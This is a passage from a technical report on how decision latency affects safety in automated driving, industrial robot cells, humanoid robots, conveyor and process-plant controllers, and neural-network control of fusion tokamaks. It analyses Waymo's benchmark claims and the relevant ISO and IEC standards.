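In 2022, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* compared Waymo's software with this model. Scanlon, Kusano and their two co-authors all worked for Waymo. They began with the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who would use the results. The team then excluded crashes that Waymo's vehicles could not have been in, such as those on faster roads, which left 72.

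The simulation replaced one of the people involved with Waymo's software. In 39 cases, that person had to respond to somebody else's surprising action. Three of these were unavoidable collisions from behind. In 20 of the other 36, the software avoided a conflict without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early for a car that might turn. The remaining 16 became conflicts that required hard braking or swerving, and the comparison used only these.

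| In 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions out of 16 could easily be chance. The injury estimates are somewhat stronger evidence, because Waymo's software had the lower risk in all six conflicts in which NIEON collided. However, all six involved another vehicle turning left across the path, so they are effectively repeated tests of one situation. The team attributes the advantage mainly to the software responding earlier. In three of the six, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

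The simulation treated delay cautiously by assigning every software module its 95th-percentile time, although the modules are unlikely to all be that slow at once. This puts Waymo's software at a disadvantage, so computing time probably does not explain its better result. The assumption is still not a worst case, and it leaves out the possibility that delays are longest in the most difficult scenes, as they were in UniAD.

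### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi without a safety driver hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off hours. The child had minor injuries. According to Waymo's account, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, the child appeared suddenly from behind a tall SUV, the software detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo said a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Thubron, in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, reports that this figure came from a peer-reviewed model.

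The two speeds imply a small difference in timing. If both drivers braked at 8.3 m/s², the robotaxi braked over about 3.0 m and the model driver over about 1.1 m. A car at 17 mph covers the 1.9 m difference in 0.25 s, so the whole claim depends on the model driver starting to brake that much later than the robotaxi.

Small changes in the assumptions affect the outcome just as much. The rows below use the same simple calculation, which leaves out the time braking force takes to build up.

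| Approach speed | Start of braking | Speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | as in Waymo's account | 6 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.15 s later | 11.5 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.25 s later (Waymo's model driver) | 14 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.35 s later | 16 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.06 s earlier | stops in time |
| 16 mph | same response time as the robotaxi | stops in time |

Attentive people surely differ in reaction time by more than a tenth of a second, so a range of impact speeds would describe them better than the single figure of 14 mph.

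Two federal agencies opened investigations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarised the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary findings in March. Video from the school and the car showed a queue of five vehicles at a junction with a stop sign. The child got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle ahead. The robotaxi, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with the right side of its front.

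These findings support what Waymo said about the approach speed and about a child coming out from between vehicles. As Land Line reports them, they don't include an impact speed or a judgement on what a human driver would have done, so the 6 mph and 14 mph figures still depend on Waymo's own account. The NTSB was still investigating at that point.

### Who chooses the benchmark

Waymo built the driving software, the model driver and the simulator that compares them. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) states that the company sets the strictness of its test by choosing the model driver's response time. The same car would compare more favorably with a model driver that responded slightly more slowly.

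In NIEON's favor, it models an always attentive driver, which is a harder standard than the average driver, and it brakes hard. Waymo also published the method in scientific papers. But the statement about Santa Monica omits the model's response time and the moment from which it was measured, so an outsider cannot check the 14 mph figure. The UN models are cruder, but their values are public, and anyone can download software that runs the second one. An independent investigator could apply several driver models to the recorded scene, each with a range of response times. If nearly all the simulated drivers hit the child at a higher speed than the robotaxi did, it would matter much less who designed the models.

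Crash records provide a check that doesn't require a model driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four areas, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. This is good evidence about the cars' overall safety in those areas, but it can't show whether the difference came from quick reactions, cautious speeds or something else.

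### When the clock should start

In Santa Monica, the clock could start when the first part of the child became visible, when she was clearly heading into the road, or when the car door opened, if any of that was visible from the robotaxi. The two results differ by only 0.25 s, so the choice of starting point could decide the comparison. NIEON is less sensitive to this choice than a fixed reaction time would be. If an annotator places the onset of surprise 0.25 s earlier but leaves the end of the ramp-up where it was, the predicted response comes only 0.25 × (1 − k) seconds earlier. If the annotator moves both points, the response comes the full 0.25 s earlier.

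Surprise also depends on what the driver expected. A child running into the road is much less surprising outside a school in the morning than on a motorway, and a driver who already thinks it possible may need less evidence before braking. A model fitted to ordinary traffic conflicts could therefore predict too slow a reaction for this scene. It would help to know whether Waymo's recordings included drivers passing schools.

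The UN rules and RSS avoid this problem by starting the clock at a measurable threshold, such as a position in the lane or a gap. But a fixed threshold ignores context, so 0.375 m of wandering is treated the same whether or not the other car is signalling. With any of these methods, the clock has to start with an event outside the car. In Tempe, a clock that started only when the software recognised an emergency would have left out more than four seconds of misjudgement.

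### Slowing down before anything happens

The NIEON model driver starts with the automated car's speed and position at the moment the conflict begins. In one crash in the Chandler study, this gave the model driver a higher injury risk than the original human driver, who had been travelling just below the speed limit. Waymo's software drove at the limit, so the model driver started at that higher speed and did not slow down in time.

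The 14 mph figure for Santa Monica therefore assumes an attentive driver who also passed the queue at 17 mph. A more careful driver might have been going slower. If the model driver needs 0.75 s to start braking, it would have stopped in time from a little under 14 mph. A person with slower reactions than the robotaxi could thus have avoided the collision by approaching 3 or 4 mph more slowly. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover such precautions, including how to drive past obstacles that block the view, and suggest a separate reference model for them. Such a model is needed because, in their own results, early precautions prevented 20 of the 36 avoidable collisions, while emergency manoeuvres prevented only 12.

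The other two standards address the point without settling it. One of the five rules of RSS is to be careful in areas with limited visibility, but how careful depends on how fast a hidden pedestrian might reasonably run out. The UN regulation requires anticipatory behaviour, but its specific pedestrian test covers only people in plain view who cross at up to 5 km/h, so it would not cover a child who runs out from between cars.

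It is also unclear whether 17 mph was too fast. Cars that crawled past every parked vehicle would obstruct traffic, and some human drivers on that street may well have been going faster. Investigators could measure how fast drivers pass the school during drop-off, then estimate what would have happened to a careful driver, say one among the slowest quarter, with an ordinary reaction time. That comparison would cover the robotaxi's choice of speed as well as its response, whereas Waymo took the speed as given when it calculated its figure.

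## How response time sets the distance between robots and people

Safety standards for industrial robots convert response time into distance, much as RSS does for cars. A robot that takes longer to stop has to stay further from people or move more slowly near them. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring, and it aims to slow or stop the robot before a person can reach it.

The usual industrial safeguard, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), is a light curtain, a row of beams around the workspace that stops the robot when someone crosses it. A laser scanner allows a more gradual response. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) models robot cells in which the scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at normal speed while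 the warning field is empty, slows steadily as a person crosses it, and stops when they enter the protective field. If the warning field extends 3 m from the robot and the protective field extends 1 m, the robot runs at half its normal speed when a person is 2 m away.

### Calculating the protective distance

The protective separation distance is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. For steady speeds and steady braking, it is:

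S = vh(Tr + Ts) + vr·Tr + Ss + C + Z

- vh is the person's speed towards the robot, usually set at 1.6 m/s, a walking pace.
- vr is the robot's speed towards the person.
- Tr is the reaction time, which ends when the robot starts to brake.
- Ts is the stopping time, from the start of braking to standstill.
- Ss is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion allowance, the distance a person or a hand can get past the sensor before it responds.
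- Z is the position uncertainty, the possible error in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The reaction time adds to the required distance twice because the person and the robot both keep moving toward each other until the robot brakes. It includes sensing, computing and sending the stop command. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) separates the time to detect the worker, including any processing in the cloud, from the time to activate the stop. If a neural network detects people, its latency is part of the detection time.

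Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s and needs 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop, and C and Z together come to 0.2 m.

| Contribution to S | Tr = 0.1 s | Tr = 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking until the robot stands still | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot moving before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.40 m |
| Robot braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion and uncertainty | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective distance S | 1.09 m | 1.87 m |

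Every extra 100 ms of reaction time adds 26 cm to the distance required between the robot and people. If people can approach from all sides, the area to keep clear around a single point grows from 3.7 to 11.0 m².

A designer who lacks the space can solve the same equation for the robot's speed. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses this version with a reaction time of 0.15 s, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a fixed allowance of 0.25 m. With a person 1 m away, the robot arm may approach at up to 0.56 m/s. A reaction time of 0.45 s would lower that limit to 0.03 m/s.

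The rule slows work considerably because it assumes the person is always walking straight at the robot. In a 15,000 s simulation, it slowed the arm to an average of 15% of its planned speed, and the arm completed 41 laps of its task. With a controller that predicted the person's movement from their acceleration, the arm completed 994 laps. That controller could also steer the arm off its planned path, so prediction alone may explain only part of the gain. Its predictions assume the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes. Parma and colleagues rely on the fixed allowance and on updating the prediction 500 times a second to compensate for the error.

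### Which standard is current

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) contain a version of this calculation. The formula above simplifies the one in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) explains that the simplification assumes the robot keeps a constant speed during the reaction time and then brakes at a constant rate.

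ISO still lists ISO/TS 15066 as current after a review in 2022, but marks it for revision (ISO, 2016). Most of its requirements now also appear in ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for robot applications and cells. That standard puts the separation distance in a normative annex, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it (ISO, 2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the old and new editions and notes that the 2011 edition did not address collaborative robots, a gap that ISO/TS 15066 filled in 2016. For a new robot cell, ISO 10218-2:2025 is therefore the document to follow.

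ISO 13855:2024 covers the positioning of safeguards on machinery in general. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives its formula as:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

K is the approach speed, and T is the overall response time, equivalent to Tr + Ts. According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, DDS is a reaching distance that replaces the older allowance C and depends on whether a person could reach over, through or under the protective field. Z here stands for supplementary distances. For a machine that stays in one place, vr and Ss are zero, and the two formulas have the same structure. The safety equipment maker Pilz adds that designers must now also count any movement of the danger point after a person triggers the safeguard.

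The robot standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date, so only that edition applies within it, even though ISO (2024) lists that edition as withdrawn. Where the robot standard differs from more general standards, the robot standard takes precedence. The allowances can differ between editions of ISO 13855, but every edition multiplies the approach speed by the response time.

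### When a slower detector is worth it

A more accurate person detector lowers Z, but if it needs more computing time, it raises Tr. The protective distance shrinks only if:

added reaction time < reduction in Z / (vh + vr)

Suppose a new detector reduces Z from 15 cm to 5 cm. At the speeds in the example, it shortens the protective distance only if it adds less than 0.10 / 2.6 = 0.038 s to the response time. An extra 20 ms would still leave the distance about 5 cm shorter, but an extra 100 ms would make it 16 cm longer. Even a perfect detector could remove only the original 15 cm, so it would lengthen the distance if it were more than 58 ms slower. In the streaming tests by Li, Wang and Ramanan, the medium detector took 26 ms longer per frame than the fast one. To offset that delay here, it would have to locate people about 7 cm more accurately.

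As with RSS, the calculation has to use the longest reaction time, so a detector that usually takes 40 ms but sometimes takes 200 ms counts as a 200 ms detector. Accuracy justifies more delay when the robot is slower. At 0.25 m/s, the break-even point for the same 10 cm rises to 54 ms.

Delay and position error are easy to compare here because the formula expresses both in metres. Z covers small errors in a detected person's position, but no term covers a person the detector misses. Extra computing time that prevents missed detections could therefore be worthwhile even if it increases S. Continuous tracking can replace the assumption that the person is always approaching. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes methods that calculate everywhere the person and the robot could reach and let the robot keep working with someone only about 0.2 m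 away.

### Times measured in a robot cell

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), four researchers at Siemens, built a cell of about 3 m by 1.5 m in which a Unitree G1 humanoid robot carried small cubes between two workstations. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* reports how long each stage of a stop takes after someone breaks the light curtain on the cell's open side.

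| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | 11 ms | data sheet |
| Input module | 4–10 ms | settings |
| Safety controller | 15–40 ms | measured |
| Wireless message | 30–39 ms | measured |
| Reception on the robot | 5–20 ms | measured |
| Robot coming to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms | measured on video |

The worst case adds up to about 1.1 s, during which a person walks 1.8 m. At most 120 ms of that passes before the robot begins to stop, so faster electronics would shorten the total only slightly. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses 0.1 s of reaction time and 0.43 s of stopping time for a robot arm, and a person walks 0.85 m over the combined time. That stopping time comes mostly from a braking rate set in software.

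The 1.1 s is slightly less than a worst case because it counts 39 ms for the wireless message, while the system waits up to 192 ms before it treats the connection as lost. With that limit, the total is about 1.27 s and the person walks 2.0 m. Ding and colleagues also cut the connection in four different ways, three times each, and the robot reached a balanced standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 s. Twelve successes are compatible with a failure rate of around 20%, and they do not say how many stops the range of 300 to 1,000 ms is based on. A full set of stopping distances is still to come.

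### Leaving the AI's timing to a separate stop

For a fixed arm behind a light curtain, a developer has a good argument for not evaluating how quickly the robot's AI decides, because a separate fast stop protects people. If a vision-language-action model plans the movements and a safety controller cuts the power when someone breaks a beam, the formula for the curtain's distance does not include the model's inference time. The distance is the same whether the model takes 50 ms or 900 ms. The safety claim still depends on the response time of the curtain, the controller and the brakes, but those parts are much easier to test.

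The argument requires the stop to be independent of the AI. If the AI also detects the people, its delay is part of Tr and has to be tested. If the AI and the stop run on the same computer, an overload can slow both. Ding and colleagues' robot also stops for obstacles detected by its onboard laser sensor, but they left this stop out of the safety argument because they had not established its reliability or independence. In Tempe, the Volvo's factory braking could have served as a separate stop, but Uber's software switched it off in autonomous mode.

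Even with separate hardware, the AI can affect how long a stop takes. If it doubled the robot's speed to 2 m/s in the worked example, the robot would need 0.6 s and 0.6 m to stop at the same braking rate. With a reaction time of 0.1 s, the protective distance S would grow from 1.09 m to 2.12 m. A heavier load could also lengthen the stop. The designer therefore has to calculate S for the most demanding movement the AI could command, or add a separate limit on the robot's speed.

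The stop must also be fast enough for the actual distance, and it protects people only from hazards it can interrupt. If an arm opens its gripper late and throws a part, stopping the arm does not stop the part. ISO 13855:2024 does not cover ejected materials or gravity falls. For such hazards, the AI's timing still needs testing, or the cell needs another safeguard, such as a solid screen.

### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

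The last requirement is that the machine is safe once it has stopped. Most machinery does this by cutting power, which engineers call Stop Category 0. In a Siemens reference design, two monitored switches cut the power, and the estimated rate of dangerous failures is 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one in 690 million hours. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap.

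Their cell therefore sends a wireless command that tells the robot to stop and stand still. The light curtain and the safety controller can meet a conventional safety rating, but the robot's part of the stop has no established failure rate. The software that receives the command runs on the same ordinary onboard computer as the balance controller, and the robot can stand safely only while that controller keeps working.

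Braking harder shortens the stopping time and so reduces S, but it can make such a robot more likely to fall. The robot can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground. If the command arrives in mid-step, it usually has to put its foot down first, and stopping too abruptly can topple it. The formula also does not account for how far the robot reaches if it falls. A robot 1.3 m tall could hit someone standing 1.09 m away even if its feet had stopped in time.

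Whether a test of a balancing robot can leave out timing depends on which part of the software is being tested. The model that decides which cube to pick up can be slow without affecting the stop, as long as other software halts the robot and keeps it balanced. The balance controller is part of a feedback loop, so too much delay can make the robot fall even if the stop command arrived on time. If a single neural network both chose the cubes and kept the robot balanced, the safety case would have to cover its timing.

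Ding and colleagues suggest limiting the robot's walking speed and adding physical protection against falls. They also describe a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop without falling and intervenes before it loses that ability. The monitor outputs a probability, which is not enough on its own to establish the failure rate that a safety rating requires.

### Standards for balancing robots in 2026

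No published ISO standard covers this problem in factories. According to a proposal hosted by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, and the standard for service robots does not apply in industry. IEEE (2025), a professional association of engineers, also found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without active balancing.

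A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements can still change. According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3 said in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and aimed to publish it around May 2028. She said the new hazards the standard has to cover include falling after a loss of power. The German standards body DIN began a project in March 2026 to adopt it.

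China's industry ministry has drafted a guideline that proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including some on safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The announcement does not cover how such robots should stop.

The first part of ISO 25785 covers only the robot. ISO plans to develop a second part separately to cover the robot's use in a workplace. ISO 10218 is divided the same way and puts the separation distance in its second part, so rules on how far people must stay from a robot that might fall could come after 2028.

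## Industrial controllers with deadlines and default actions

An industrial controller often has to decide by a fixed moment, and its designers specify in advance what happens if it doesn't. A late decision in Doom reduced the player's score, but on a production line it can be useless because the part has already gone past. Shin and colleagues tested this case in a conveyor simulator, where they repeated their comparison of a teacher and a learned model.

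### A conveyor that passes parts by default

Each part passes under a camera and, 400 ms later, reaches a diverter, a gate that can push it off the belt. The controller can pass the part, reject it, send it for rework or refer it to a person. If no decision arrives in time, the default action is to let the part through. The learned model receives a sentence describing the part, whereas the exact teacher applies a fixed table to the part's true state. The penalty is 100 for a defective part that gets through, 20 for a wrongly rejected part, 10 for a line stop, 5 for a referral and 1 for a rework.

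The team added a delay after each answer and ran ten episodes of 500 parts at each setting. The table shows the mean cost per part.

| Added delay | Exact teacher | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| 200 ms | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| 370 ms | 0.03 | 1.25 |
| 380 ms | 0.03 | 7.52 |
| 400 and 600 ms | 7.52 | 7.52 |

With no added delay, the model costs 0.84 more per part than the teacher, calculated from unrounded values. Almost all of this difference comes from defective parts that the model lets through. About 7.5% of parts are defective, the model lets through 11.2% of those, and each one costs 100. On 300 test sentences, the model chose the teacher's action 97.7% of the time but made only 21 of the 26 rejections, so its overall accuracy did not reveal how often it made the most costly errors.

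Delays of up to 380 ms do not increase the teacher's cost. From 400 ms, every decision is late, every part passes, and both policies have a cost of 7.52. Choosing at random is worse on this line than always missing the deadline, with a cost of 8.87.

The figure of 7.52 assumes that parts pass by default. With the same weights, rejecting every part by default would give a loss of about 18.5, so passing is the better default here. If each escaped defect had a weight of 1,000, as it might for a brake component, passing every part would give a loss of about 75, and rejecting would give a much smaller one. The loss from delay therefore depends partly on which default the designers chose before the line started.

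### Two ways to divide the same loss

The teacher with no delay and the model with a 400 ms delay differ by 7.49 per part. As in Doom, the share of this difference attributed to the delay depends on whether the evaluator first adds the delay or replaces the teacher with the model.

| Order of changes | Time component | Quality component |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the teacher, then swap in the model | 7.49 | 0 |
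| Swap in the model, then delay it | 6.65 | 0.84 |

In the first row, the quality component is zero because neither policy's decisions have any effect after the deadline. A better model would therefore not improve the result until the developer removes the delay.

### Jitter and load near the deadline

The simulator updates every 20 ms, so an answer has to arrive by 380 ms to take effect before the part reaches the diverter. With an added delay of 380 ms, the teacher just meets this limit. The learned model typically takes another 3.7 ms, so all of its decisions arrive late.

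Jitter makes this threshold less sharp. When the team varied the teacher's delay by up to 50 ms either side of a 360 ms mean, 30.4% of decisions were late and the cost rose from 0.03 to 2.06. Around a mean of 400 ms, jitter lowered the cost from 7.52 to 5.43 because about 30% of decisions arrived in time. A prediction based only on the mean delay would have been no loss in the first case and a complete loss in the second.

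Load on the computer had a similar effect. When the team ran four episodes at once, the model's median response time was 3.7 ms, but the 99th percentile was 66.7 ms. With an added delay of 340 ms, which leaves 40 ms to spare, 7.3% of decisions were late. When the team ran five episodes one at a time, the 99th percentile fell to 4.1–4.3 ms, and at most 0.4% of decisions were late on average.

The late share also varied between two nearly identical versions of the line. It rose from 7.3% at 340 ms to 13.1% at 360 ms on one, and from 0.2% to 31.2% on the other. A single measurement of the tail would not have predicted either version's behaviour well.

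On a real line, a slow answer can also delay the next one. The test left this out because its added delay never held up the next request. Parts arrive every 240 ms. If a model needed 300 ms for each part and handled one at a time, it would answer 300 ms after the first part arrived, 360 ms after the second and 420 ms after the third. Every later part would miss the deadline too, although the model never takes longer than 300 ms to compute an answer.

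The belt can also wait for each decision, much as a robot arm can pause. In that setup, delay reduced the quantity of output rather than its quality. The model's cost stayed at about 0.9 even with a delay of 600 ms, but the line handled only 60 parts a minute, compared with 250 when it kept moving.

### Time budgets in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have similar deadlines, with more at stake. If the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit, called the trip point, an automatic function closes a valve before the vessel can burst. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) describes the parts of such a system as sensors, a logic solver (the safety controller) and final elements such as valves. The safety system must share none of these parts with the ordinary process controls, according to the *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a refining-industry magazine.

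IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software, and IEC 61511 is its counterpart for the process industries. IEC 61511 requires designers to state the response time needed to reach a safe state, according to Instrumentation Tools' *Response time requirements for the SIS system*. The longest response time must be shorter than the process safety time, which the Siemens manual *Configuring the safety program* defines as how long the process can run uncontrolled without becoming dangerous.

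Engineers disagree about when the process safety time starts. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden (2022) counts from the trip point because the time of the original fault may be unknown. The PTQ article counts from the fault and uses a separate term for the time after the trip point. Suppose the pressure takes 20 s to reach the trip point and another 10 s to become dangerous. The process safety time is then 10 s if counted from the trip point and 30 s if counted from the fault. An engineer who compared a 15 s response with the 30 s figure would approve a system that acts 5 s too late.

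The budget below is for a hypothetical plant. It allows 10 s from the trip point to danger. The growth rates are Dearden's suggestions for how much each part slows as it ages, compounded over ten years.

| Stage | When new | Growth per year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | 0.50 s | 2% | 0.61 s |
| Input and output modules | 0.10 s | 0.5% | 0.11 s |
| Timer that ignores brief spikes | 1.00 s | none | 1.00 s |
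| Safety controller, two cycles of 100 ms | 0.20 s | 0.5% | 0.21 s |
| Valve that tends to stick | 3.00 s | 7% | 6.04 s |
| Total | 4.80 s | | 7.97 s |

A common rule of thumb limits the response time to half the process safety time, here 5 s, so the new system passes. Dearden considers this rule somewhat arbitrary because it ignores the equipment and how long it stays in service. His own growth rates are also rough, and he recommends replacing them with experience from the plant. They still show that the risk lies mainly in the valve, which accounts for nearly all the added time.

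A learned fault detector that added 50 ms would lengthen this response by about 1%. The PTQ article gives an estimated response time of 15 to 60 s for a safety function in a real project, so the effect there would be even smaller. In such plants, a model that recognises a fault a few seconds earlier is more useful than one that computes faster.

### Scan cycles and watchdogs

An industrial controller usually works in scan cycles. It reads its inputs, runs its program, sets its outputs and starts again. If a signal changes just after the controller has read its inputs, the controller doesn't detect the change until the next cycle, so the budget allows for two cycles.

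A watchdog timer limits the delay if the program stalls. The program has to reset the timer regularly, and if it doesn't, the watchdog switches the outputs to their default state. After ten years, the example has 2.03 s to spare, so the watchdog could wait almost that long for a stalled model before closing the valve. A shorter limit would leave more margin but cause more needless shutdowns.

The watchdog checks only that the program is still running on time. A model that promptly outputs a normal pressure reading for an overfull vessel still resets the timer. The default action must also be safe for the process. Closing a fuel valve is usually safe, but closing a cooling-water valve may cause an accident.

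To show that a program will always finish in time, engineers need its worst-case execution time on a given computer, for any input and hardware state. They can calculate an upper limit on this time from the code and a model of the processor, whereas measurement alone gives a lower limit.

The running time of a simple neural network is easier to analyse than that of much conventional software, because the network does the same arithmetic for every input. UniAD's extra path calculation and a language model's varying answer length remove that advantage. Even with fixed arithmetic, the running time depends on where the processor has stored the data and what else the computer is doing.

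### Standards for AI in safety functions

IEC and ISO cover AI in a separate technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function, using a conventional safety function to guard AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to design safety functions. The report describes risks and methods but sets no requirements.

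The newer TS 22440 has parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part includes the first two uses in its scope, and BSI says the work also considers how security threats can affect safety. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The comment period on the committee draft of the examples part closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, but a draft at that stage can still change.

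As with the robot behind a light curtain, a model's computing time counts towards the budget only if the safety function depends on the model. Neither document could set a single time limit for all plants, because the process safety time varies with the process.

### Fitting a neural network into a fusion control loop

A tokamak is an experimental fusion device that uses magnetic fields to hold a hot plasma in a ring-shaped chamber. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to control the 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. TCV's control loop runs 10,000 times a second, so each cycle lasts 100 microseconds. Signal processing and logging take half of that, which leaves 50 microseconds for the network.

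The team met this limit by training with two networks but running only one on the machine. The critic, which judges actions during training, has 718,337 parameters and a memory of earlier steps. The policy has 266,280 parameters and no memory, so it fits into the processor's fast cache. The team removed everything needed only for training, compiled the policy into machine code and checked its timing before each use. The simulator also included sensor and power-supply delays and gave the policy observations that were one step old, so the policy learned to act despite these delays.

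Limiting the critic to the policy's size and design made the resulting policy notably worse. A tight deadline for running the policy therefore need not restrict the critic that trains it. But the team did not test a larger policy with more computing time, so nobody knows how much the 50 µs limit reduced decision quality.

The policy is almost exactly the same size as the Doom model, which took about 2 ms per decision on the Linux computer, or 40 times the tokamak's limit. The Doom figure includes a request to a server, so the two are not quite comparable. Still, a model's size is a poor guide to its delay without knowing the software and the computer.

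The policy stabilised a plasma whose vertical instability grew at a rate of 1.4 kHz. If this means that a disturbance grows by a factor of e about every 0.7 milliseconds, an uncorrected one grows by 15% in one control cycle and about fourfold in ten. The controller might therefore miss one cycle with little harm, but missing ten in a row could lose the plasma. Degrave and colleagues state that their policy is not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses. They recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock for tokamaks that cannot tolerate certain disruptions. The fallback also has a deadline, because it must take over while the plasma is still recoverable.

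Later work has improved both the decisions and the timing. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) reports up to 65% better shape accuracy in simulation and includes new experiments on TCV. *Experimental validation of a fast control-oriented, physics-informed surrogate model* (2026) describes a network that reconstructs the plasma's shape on TCV within 100 µs. Calculating exponentials took about 80% of the network's computing time, and storing the results for reuse nearly halved the total.

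Other designs keep the slower model out of the fast loop. In *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, Marshall, Jones and colleagues (2026) use eight networks at MAST Upgrade, a British tokamak, to calculate how changes in the coil currents would alter the plasma's shape. The networks provide a new result every 5 to 5.6 ms. A conventional loop uses the latest result every 100 µs and never waits for a new one. If a result is late, the loop uses an older estimate of the coils' effect but still responds to current measurements. In a separate test, the eight networks took 0.93 ms at the 99th percentile, so timing the networks alone would have underestimated the update time in the control system more than fivefold.

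### Acting before the instability appears

Prediction can give a controller more time to act. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. A tearing instability breaks up the magnetic structure that confines the plasma and often leads to a disruption. A controller that responds only after the instability appears may act too late. They therefore trained a network to estimate the risk 25 ms ahead and rewarded the controller for high plasma pressure only while the predicted risk stayed below a threshold.

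Later analysis of one discharge without the controller showed that the network could have warned of the instability 200 ms in advance. The controller updates at least every 10 ms, so it would have had about 20 chances to act. The network estimates risk only 25 ms ahead, so such an early warning shows that it detected dangerous conditions, not that it could predict when the instability would start.

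Early warning did not always help. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end of the main phase. With the most cautious threshold, 0.2, an instability ended the plasma despite a warning 300 ms earlier. The controller tried to reduce the heating power, but it was already at a minimum that the operators had set and the training had not included. Faster computing would not have prevented this failure, but training with the real limit might have improved the controller's earlier decisions. Each threshold was tested in only one discharge, so the comparison can't establish which is best.

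Edge-localized modes are bursts of energy at the edge of the plasma. Neural networks can forecast them about 8 ms ahead, which *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2026) describes as barely enough time to use the coils that suppress them. The control cycle for this task at DIII-D is 2 ms, of which the network may use 0.2 ms. Forecasting further ahead would give the coils more time but would probably be less reliable.

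### Whether percentiles can support a worst-case claim

A 99th percentile doesn't limit how long the slowest 1% of decisions can take. Marshall and colleagues measured an average time of 50 µs and a 99th percentile of 190 µs for a single network. If a 10 kHz loop had to wait for this network, about 100 of the 10,000 decisions in a one-second experiment would take at least 190 µs, or nearly two cycles.

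IEC 61508 requires a rarely needed safety function at safety integrity level 2, the second of four levels, to have a probability of failing when needed below 1%. If the deadline equals the model's 99th-percentile response time, 1% of answers are late. Those late answers alone use up the allowance, leaving none for broken sensors or stuck valves.

The slowest observed case is more informative, but it depends on how long the test ran. Chen and colleagues timed their networks for 20 s, usually at 1,000 decisions a second. For the tearing predictor, the 99th percentile response time was 16 µs and the slowest response after start-up took 120 µs, both far below the 600 µs available. In the tests of single models, no run with real-time priority missed a deadline. But 20,000 decisions without a miss show only, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about one in 6,700, which at 1,000 decisions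 a second could still mean a miss about every seven seconds.

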